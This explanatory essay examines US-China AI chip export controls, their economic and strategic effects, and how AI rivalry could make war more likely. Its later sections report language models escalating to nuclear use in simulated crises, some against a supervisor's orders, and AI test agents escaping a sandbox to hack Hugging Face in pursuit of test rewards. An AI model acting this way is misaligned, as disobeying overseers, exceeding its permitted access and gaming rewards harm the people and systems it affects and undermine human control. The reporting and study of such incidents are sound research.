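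In the end China stopped the sales. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. Officials then pressed Chinese companies not to order the chip. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s.

### The H200: many licences, few deliveries

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which Washington had kept out of China since 2022, and nearly seven times that of the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, began to judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

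Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales* (2026) lists the conditions for selling the chips to China. Sellers could not reduce supply to American customers, and could ship no more than half as many chips to China as to the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen for compliance with export rules, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The chips therefore had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, so the government could charge a 25% tariff on arrival and get a share of the revenue without an export tax.

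Chinese companies wanted many of these chips. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the normally confidential licensing record. According to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties, and BIS had approved 879,868 by 11 May. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, while Tencent received approval for all 150,000 it sought.

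The committee pointed out that over 30% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). This criticism is weakened by the fact that the Pentagon had listed Tencent in January 2025 but did not formally list the other three until June 2026, after BIS had approved their licences. Companies already listed when BIS decided account for about 17% of the chips. That is still a large share, given that BIS described the earlier rules as meant to keep chips "critical for military advantage" from China.

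Few of the chips arrived. About ten Chinese companies had clearance by May, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August but still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In the quarter to 25 October it sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in China. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive, announced that shipments had stopped.

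By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting China's permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report that Financial Express cites. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At about $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters had reported the previous winter, $2.4 billion buys around 90,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or one of the figures is wrong.

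Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the halt on China. "I think what we have seen is a paucity of orders", he told CNBC on 20 November, adding that China was trying to build its own chips (Asianet Newsable, *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*). The licensing record supports only part of this. Companies clearly wanted the chips, since they applied for 3.4 million, but BIS approved a quarter of that number and Beijing kept out most of the approved chips. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused delivery before Nvidia stopped shipping (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

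Nvidia has not explained its decision, but politics at home may have contributed. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Huang had resigned five days earlier amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating for possibly diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export compliance. Under this pressure, Nvidia may have seen little to gain from a small, unpopular line of business.

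### Renting the chips instead

While politicians argued about the H200, Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. The 2023 rule covered chips for companies headquartered in China, but it did not clearly cover renting those companies time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Southeast Asian countries soon became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Bessent saw little sense in banning sales to companies that could lease the same computing power overseas.

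The rule that closed this route took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the seller knows that they are for a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to customers from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and to foreign subsidiaries of their companies. According to the National Law Review, 758 H100s or H200s, or four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system, would exceed the threshold. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 chips with the same TPP as the H100, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster's capacity. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several sites, because the rule counts the combined capacity of linked data centres.

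Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

The restrictions have gaps. They do not apply to data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. They also exempt "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos to users, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The exemption spares ordinary online business, but chips used to recommend videos can also train language models, and American officials cannot easily tell from outside how the chips are being used. Smuggling also weakens the restrictions.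 Investigators recently found Nvidia's B300 chips, which are far more powerful than the H200, in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

The legal basis is also doubtful. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already required a licence for chips that mainly served Chinese renters, so companies that thought they were obeying the law may have broken it. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. A court may question BIS's claim that it already had that authority.

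Some of the burden falls on friendly countries. The United Arab Emirates needs licences, as do the five countries that American officials consider likely points of diversion. Chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for those without a separate approval.

### What the controls have cost American companies

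In the financial year that ended in January 2025, before the H20 ban, Nvidia earned $17.1 billion in China, 13% of its revenue. Huang said that the Chinese market for AI chips could soon be worth $50 billion a year. Nvidia has since grown faster while relying less on China. Its revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, and licensed sales to China made up about 2% of it. The company forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre chips to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

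These results weaken the argument that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to pay for research, at least for now. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule on overseas data centres could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress replied that it would make no difference, because other customers were waiting for the chips. Both may be right, since Jefferies counted the customers Nvidia would lose, while Kress considered how many chips it could make. As long as demand exceeds supply, losing a customer costs Nvidia little, but if the data-centre boom ended, losing China would reduce its revenue.

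Other companies do not have buyers waiting to replace their Chinese customers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which make chip-making machines, earned roughly two fifths of their revenue in China in their 2024 financial years. In 2024 Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and his colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. Around the announcements, the suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5% more than overall market movements would predict, a combined loss of some $130 billion in market value. The suppliers also lost revenue and cut jobs, and the researchers found little sign that they had found new customers to replace the Chinese ones. The $130 billion reflects the damage investors expected, but the falls in revenue and employment had already happened.

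### What the controls have cost China

The best evidence for controls is the small output of Chinese factories. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, later put the figure at about 800,000, in part because Huawei was using up a stockpile, which included parts that an intermediary had ordered from TSMC without disclosing that they were for Huawei. In December 2025 McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, multiplied the announced performance of Huawei's future chips by estimates of its production. He concluded that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and only about 2% in 2027. McGuire favours strict controls, and no one outside Huawei knows its true output, but even if his figures were doubled, Huawei would be far behind Nvidia.

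The H200 licences look generous next to these estimates. BIS approved more chips in about five months than Huawei made in all of 2025, even by the highest estimate, and each H200 was more powerful than Huawei's best chip that year. If Beijing had allowed the imports, they would probably have added more to China's computing power than a year of Huawei's production.

Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to extrapolate from known cases and traders' claims. The *Financial Times* found that Chinese dealers sold at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the H20 ban. On 8 December 2025, the same day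 Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

Smuggling shows that some chips get past the controls, but also that the controls work to some extent. Chinese buyers would not pay a premium for chips without a warranty if they could get equivalent ones at home.

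Chinese developers have themselves complained of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for him and that the ban on advanced chips was. In a December 2025 paper, DeepSeek attributed gaps in its V3.2 model's general knowledge partly to having trained it with less compute than its leading competitors used. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Developers have an interest in blaming a lack of chips for their shortcomings. Tencent had less reason to exaggerate when it told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because of the supply of AI chips, since investors do not reward a company for falling short.

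Even so, the best Chinese models have stayed roughly half a year behind the American ones, a smaller gap than their large deficit in compute would suggest. DeepSeek became known for getting more out of each chip, and scarcity gave it good reason to try. Its success is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems, because it trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had sold legally before the October 2023 rule. Later models are a better test, though there is no way to know how good they would have been with unlimited chips.

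The controls have also helped Chinese chip makers find customers. Revenue at Cambricon, one of Huawei's domestic competitors, rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, from a very low base. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in Beijing told Global Times that controls risk raising costs and fragmenting supply chains, although competition can also speed up innovation.

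The evidence for a military effect is the weakest. In 2022 Georgetown researchers found 97 AI chips in the public purchase records of the People's Liberation Army, nearly all of them American-designed. The full number must be larger, since armies do not publish everything they buy. But an army that needs only dozens of chips can get them through intermediaries despite the controls. The controls can limit how much AI China as a whole develops and uses, and therefore the AI available to its army, but they are unlikely to keep American chips out of a particular weapon.

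### What happened with CoCom

The United States has tried a long technology embargo before. From 1949 to 1994, it and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep arms and strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty. Its members met in Paris and agreed on lists of restricted goods by consensus. Each member enforced the lists under its own laws and could veto another's request for an exception.

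The embargo held back Soviet computing, though historians cannot say by how much. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964. The copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet spies stole a great deal of Western technology, including chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines, but Soviet factories still struggled to produce reliable chips in quantity. Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* that copying ensured that the Soviet industry would stay behind. The planned economy and the decision to copy probably did at least as much damage as the embargo.

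A panel of the US National Academies estimated in 1987 that the American economy lost $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 because of export controls. Most of the loss was in sales to other Western countries, not to the Soviet bloc, because foreign manufacturers avoided American parts that came with restrictions. Companies in the Emirates and Israel now have the same incentive to avoid American chips, although there are few alternatives to Nvidia's.

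The allies quarrelled with the United States over CoCom because they had more trade to lose. Under British pressure, they shortened the lists of restricted goods in 1954, and in 1957 Britain stopped applying stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union. The worst dispute came in 1982, when Ronald Reagan forbade foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to supply a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months. In 1987 it emerged that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union machinery that could make quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol in protest, but Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

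Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* finds that the allies cooperated best on controlling a short list of goods with clear military value and resisted when Washington tried to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole. The chip controls could meet similar resistance because they deliberately cover all of China. Washington has an advantage it lacked in the 1950s, since a handful of companies in a few friendly countries make the chips and the machines that produce them. But China is a far larger customer than the Soviet Union ever was, and its private companies compete fiercely to replace American products. Unlike CoCom, the Cold War export-control body it replaced, the Wassenaar Arrangement gives members no veto over each other's sales. Washington therefore bargains with the Dutch and Japanese separately and claims authority over foreign goods that contain American technology, a claim similar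 to one Reagan relied on in 1982.

### Does dependence restrain a rival or provoke it?

Dale Copeland, a political scientist who studies trade and war, argues that a country dependent on imports has a reason to keep the peace if it expects to go on buying what it needs, but sees its dependence as a danger to escape if it expects its supplier to cut it off. Chip sales could therefore restrain Beijing only if Chinese leaders believed that the sales would continue and that Washington would not exploit China's dependence on them.

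American officials have given them little reason to believe it. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim of selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found the remark insulting and that it helped to prompt the campaign against the chip. Lutnick had described the case for sales accurately, but the strategy works badly when Chinese buyers know that its aim is to make them dependent.

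China was already seeking substitutes for foreign chips when Washington restricted AI chip sales. Made in China 2025 had set targets for domestic supply years earlier. The controls made that effort more urgent and brought Chinese chipmakers customers. Selling China more chips now would probably not end the effort, because Beijing turned away H200s that Chinese companies wanted, accepting slower AI development in the short run to protect the market for Chinese chips.

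The United States reacted in much the same way when it was the dependent party. After China restricted rare earths in April 2025, Washington negotiated and accepted a truce in October. It also set out to end its dependence. In July the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. Dependence made both governments cautious for a few months, but their programmes to end it will last for years.

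Chinese companies have lost their legal supply of Nvidia chips twice in 19 months, first by order of the US government and then by Nvidia's own decision. A company that had planned its data centres around American chips would have had to change its plans both times. A steady policy, whether it allowed or prohibited sales, might have had a different effect.

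## How could competition over AI make war more likely?

Most trade conflicts end without armed conflict, and the United States and China have so far kept theirs within a truce. Karl Mueller, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the AI race could lead to war only if two things happened. AI would have to give leaders a new reason to use force, such as the fear of falling behind for good, and deterrence would have to fail, so that an attack seemed worth its risks.

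Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came during an arms race, but only three of the other 71. Critics replied that he had counted each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars supplied most of the wars in his data. Paul Diehl recounted the disputes in 1983 and found that only a quarter of those that followed a mutual build-up led to war, while 10 of 13 wars broke out without one. Susan Sample later compared the two methods and concluded that build-ups did make war more likely, but she then found this effect among major powers only before the nuclear age.

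Even the earlier link may not mean that arming causes war, since governments also arm because they expect a war. These studies measure military strength and spending, whereas companies pay for most of the AI race. The record therefore gives little reason to think that competition over AI would by itself lead to war. The more serious worry is that AI could weaken whatever has kept nuclear-armed rivals from fighting since 1945.

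### Less time and more machine advice

Suppose an army uses AI to find its rival's missile launchers within seconds. The rival now has to fire sooner or lose the launchers, so it drops some of the human checks that slow it down, and the first army has to hurry too. An officer who has two minutes to decide and can't see how an AI system reached its recommendation will probably follow it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American inquiry found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. A sceptical officer can catch a system's error. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real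 attack to involve far more missiles.

Rendall and colleagues worry that AI short of superintelligence might miss what people grasp intuitively. They also expect automation to appeal to weaker nuclear powers that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a counterattack even if an American strike had killed the leadership.

But people under pressure also make terrible mistakes when their computers give them correct information. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's computers showed the plane climbing, but the crew believed they were under attack and reported that it was descending. Good advice from a machine could prevent such errors if officers listened to it.

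Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. These promises do not cover the assessments and options that staff officers may prepare with AI before a leader decides.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

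Researchers have tested what such advice might look like by having language models play national leaders or advise them. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models act for invented countries. All the models escalated, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in the same simulated US-China crisis. In a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Newer models have since replaced the ones these three teams used.

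The best-known study of 2026 is *AI Arms and Influence*, by Payne of King's College London. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed superpowers through a crisis, such as a contest over resources or a threat to the regime's survival. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that side.

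AI models used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Deadlines changed the results a great deal. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them in every game and won three quarters of its games against other models.

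The results produced headlines such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). All-out nuclear war, however, occurred in only three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals include these accidents among the model's own actions. Payne says in his text which wars were accidents, but the totals alone would mislead a reader.

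Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI found less extreme behaviour in a much larger test. They asked eight models about 380,000 questions based on 151 short scenarios, varying the country concerned and the wording. In the scenarios about escalation, between 8% and 23% of each model's answers involved nuclear threats or use, and nearly all of those were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

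Payne's results differ partly because his games averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the design. Payne's games had a winner and a loser, so a losing player had little to gain from restraint, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation and did not score it.

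Small changes in wording can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a board game in which a nuclear power could destroy a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, playing a side that was already winning, launched in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to write out its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93%, but when it was told to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more after prompts that primed them for coercion, while prompts about norms greatly reduced escalation.

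None of this shows what a real government would do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games played by language models produce data about language models. Human players bring their careers, cultures and professional beliefs to a game, and analysts most want to learn how those people reason under stress. There is also no war between nuclear powers to check the results against. Panda and Reddie find it unsurprising that models escalate, because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Payne himself calls his scenarios artificial and says no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

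The simulations are more informative about the advice models give. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer in a hurry would ask once and would not know that asking again might have produced a different recommendation.

### Power that nobody can count

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that, because war is costly for both sides, two governments that agreed on who would win could usually find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. One of his explanations for why wars happen anyway is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them.

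AI adds to this private knowledge, because neither side can see the models that the other's companies have not released. Rendall and colleagues also write that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Both sides could then expect to win.

Governments can badly misjudge the military balance without AI. Russia could count Ukraine's tanks and aircraft in 2022, yet its planners expected to take Kyiv within days. Uncertainty could also make leaders more careful. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon points out that a general who suspects that hackers are inside his systems will have less confidence in any complicated attack. He calls this a possible "mild force for peace", provided that both sides have the same doubts. If only one side could remove the other's hackers from its own systems, it would have more reason to attack.

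Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who wrote the collection's opening essay, agrees that ambiguity is the main danger, but she concludes that faster development could steady relations. She thinks the riskiest time is before AGI, when each side knows that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close its rival is. The longer this period lasts, the more chances each side has to misjudge the other. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to forecast the effects of sanctions or a blockade and how a rival would interpret a move. Each country could keep its own system and share only the methods and the format of the results.

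This argument depends more on openness than on speed. Kreps assumes that governments can see their rivals' test results and the scale of their training, and she admits that a country that discloses its progress may lose out to one that hides it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that competition pushes companies and states to cut corners on safety, which makes speed itself a danger. A race also gives each side more reason to hide its progress, so speeding up could reduce the openness that Kreps's argument depends on. Rival governments would find it hard to trust a shared forecast from AI systems whose advice on nuclear strikes can change with the language they reason in.

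### Fear of a rival's sudden lead

A state that expects to be much weaker in a few years may prefer to fight now. In 1914 German generals argued for war with Russia soon, because they expected Russia to finish rearming by about 1917. AI could create the same fear if one country's systems began to improve themselves rapidly and its rival expected to fall permanently behind.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using this fear to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. They argue that a state has reason to stop a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it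 succeeds and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI.

A state trying to stop a rival from gaining an AI monopoly could begin with espionage and covert sabotage of the training process, go on to cyberattacks on the project's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Data centres are large and hard to protect, so no state could expect to finish such a project undisturbed, and none would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that this already describes relations among the leading AI powers. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and let rivals learn more about what goes on inside them.

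The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak in several places. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could see a rival's AI progress clearly enough to know when to strike, or be sure that sabotage would work, whereas a missile attack is hard to miss. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that deterrence needs a line that both sides can see clearly, and that AI improving itself is too vague a line and may come too late. Under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an attack, but to stop a rival's AI project it has to attack first, and the project may look like ordinary business.

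Attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage at best delays them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that American and Israeli agencies are widely thought to have made, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret weapons programme. An AI programme would be even harder to set back if the government had copied its model to several sites.

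Mueller considers how to deter attacks on AI projects. Protecting every laboratory, power line and engineer would be expensive, and an attacker could target whatever was left exposed. Threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. A state that is losing the race may not fear retaliation in kind, since it could gain from an exchange that damaged both countries' AI projects. The remaining possibility is reassurance, and Mueller mentions deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack so that Beijing would know it could still stop a project it feared.

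He also thinks China may not want to attack. Its leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what they could and try to make better use of it, in which case bombing the laboratories would be counterproductive. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That would lower the risk of preventive war, but also make governments careless about losing control of AI. The group is more worried about Taiwan, where the race raises the stakes of a dispute that could already lead to war.

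Covert sabotage is much easier to imagine than an open attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres. The danger is that a country that discovered the sabotage would have to guess whether it was an isolated operation or the beginning of something larger.

### Threats to nuclear forces

AI might undermine a country's ability to retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack. It could combine data from satellites, sonar and other sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, make missile defence far more effective, or break into the systems leaders use to send orders to their forces. China may feel this threat more than the United States does, since it had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 by the Pentagon's estimate, while the American stockpile was about 3,700.

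Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat all three, even against superintelligence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so an AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer, and the defender can use decoys to make it harder. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where foreign submarine hunters could not follow.

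A perfect missile shield would fail too, because states can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. They could smuggle small devices into the enemy's country or send them towards its ports by underwater drone. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence. To guard against hacking, governments could isolate their command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use random codes printed on paper. Even a successful hack would probably disable nuclear forces only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons.

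Fearon thinks a huge lead in AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another, unless the AI could control the minds of generals and presidents. In such a world, he remarks, nuclear weapons might not even be among the five worst problems. Nuclear weapons let the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war prevail in a confrontation between major powers, even if it is the weaker side. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by countries many times richer.

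Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Fearon that people can know the limits of superintelligence. They compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This objection would apply to any prediction about superintelligence, including that it would make a first strike possible, so it is a reason to be less certain of Fearon's view but does not support the opposite one.

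The countermeasures also take time and bring dangers of their own, as Fearon acknowledges. A state that feels its forces becoming vulnerable may build more weapons or prepare to launch them faster. The Pentagon reports that China is developing the ability to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. This protects its missiles from a first strike, but it leaves Chinese leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. AI could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it never gives any state the means to win a nuclear war.

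### A company's accident taken for an attack

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, create another risk. A company's agents might break into a foreign government's network by mistake. That government would see a skilled intrusion from a firm that works with a rival's military, and might conclude that the rival had ordered it.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them left their supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring software worked. Companies' agents also entered other outside systems that year, including an Australian government portal. Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face case and an incident report from Britain's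 AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get the rewards companies train them to seek.

The delay in tracing the attack on Hugging Face is worrying. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and the company disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A foreign ministry in Hugging Face's position would have had evidence of a large, coordinated intrusion for a week, with no innocent explanation for it.

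Officials have suspected the wrong culprit in a cyberattack before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, hackers entered hundreds of American military computers, and some officials suspected the Iraqi government. Investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli.

That affair ended harmlessly, as most do. Mueller sees strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, because leaders choose whether to fight and usually have time to think. States have also tolerated a lot of deliberate hacking. When Russian military hackers released the NotPetya virus in 2017, it caused about $10 billion in damage across many countries, and Western governments responded with sanctions and indictments.

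An accident is more dangerous when a government already has a reason to fight. In 1898 the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour, killing more than 260 men. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, much of the American press blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war within ten weeks. A later study for the US Navy concluded that a fire in a coal bunker had probably caused the explosion. The United States was already quarrelling with Spain over Cuba, so the explosion was not the only cause of the war, but it made compromise harder.

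A rogue AI agent that entered a Chinese military network during a confrontation over Taiwan could do the same. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Promptly reporting the intrusion through it could help, but Washington could only pass on what the company had found out.

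## Why do rivals keep racing when restraint would suit both?

A war over AI would hurt both the United States and China, and so would an AI system that escaped its makers' control. Each government could lower these risks by slowing down, but if it slows down alone, its rival may pull ahead. Its best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, helps to distinguish races that are hard to stop from races that continue only because neither side trusts the other. Which kind the AI race is depends largely on how dangerous the two governments believe racing to be.

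### One race, three different games

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Countries A and B each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 for its lead and the other gets −5 for falling behind. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 0. Racing can also cause a disaster, such as losing control of an AI system, which takes 100 from each country's payoff, whoever caused it. The chance of disaster is q if one country races and p if both do. On average, a country that races alone gets 5 − 100q, the country it leaves behind gets −5 − 100q, and two racing countries get −100p each.

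| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1%, p = 3% | 3 | 4 | −6 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| q = 4%, p = 6% | 3 | 1 | −9 | −6 | Stag hunt |
| q = 4%, p = 12% | 3 | 1 | −9 | −12 | Restraint always pays |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects who each gain by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither confessed. Suppose q is 1% and p is 3%. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets −3 by racing and −6 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get −3 when they could each have had 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

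In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a hare. With q at 4% and p at 6%, A does better to hold back if B does, since joint restraint brings it 3 and racing alone brings 1. But if B races, A loses less by racing too. Each country will hold back if it is more than 60% sure that the other will. Two countries that both want restraint can still end up racing, with a payoff of −6, because they doubt each other.

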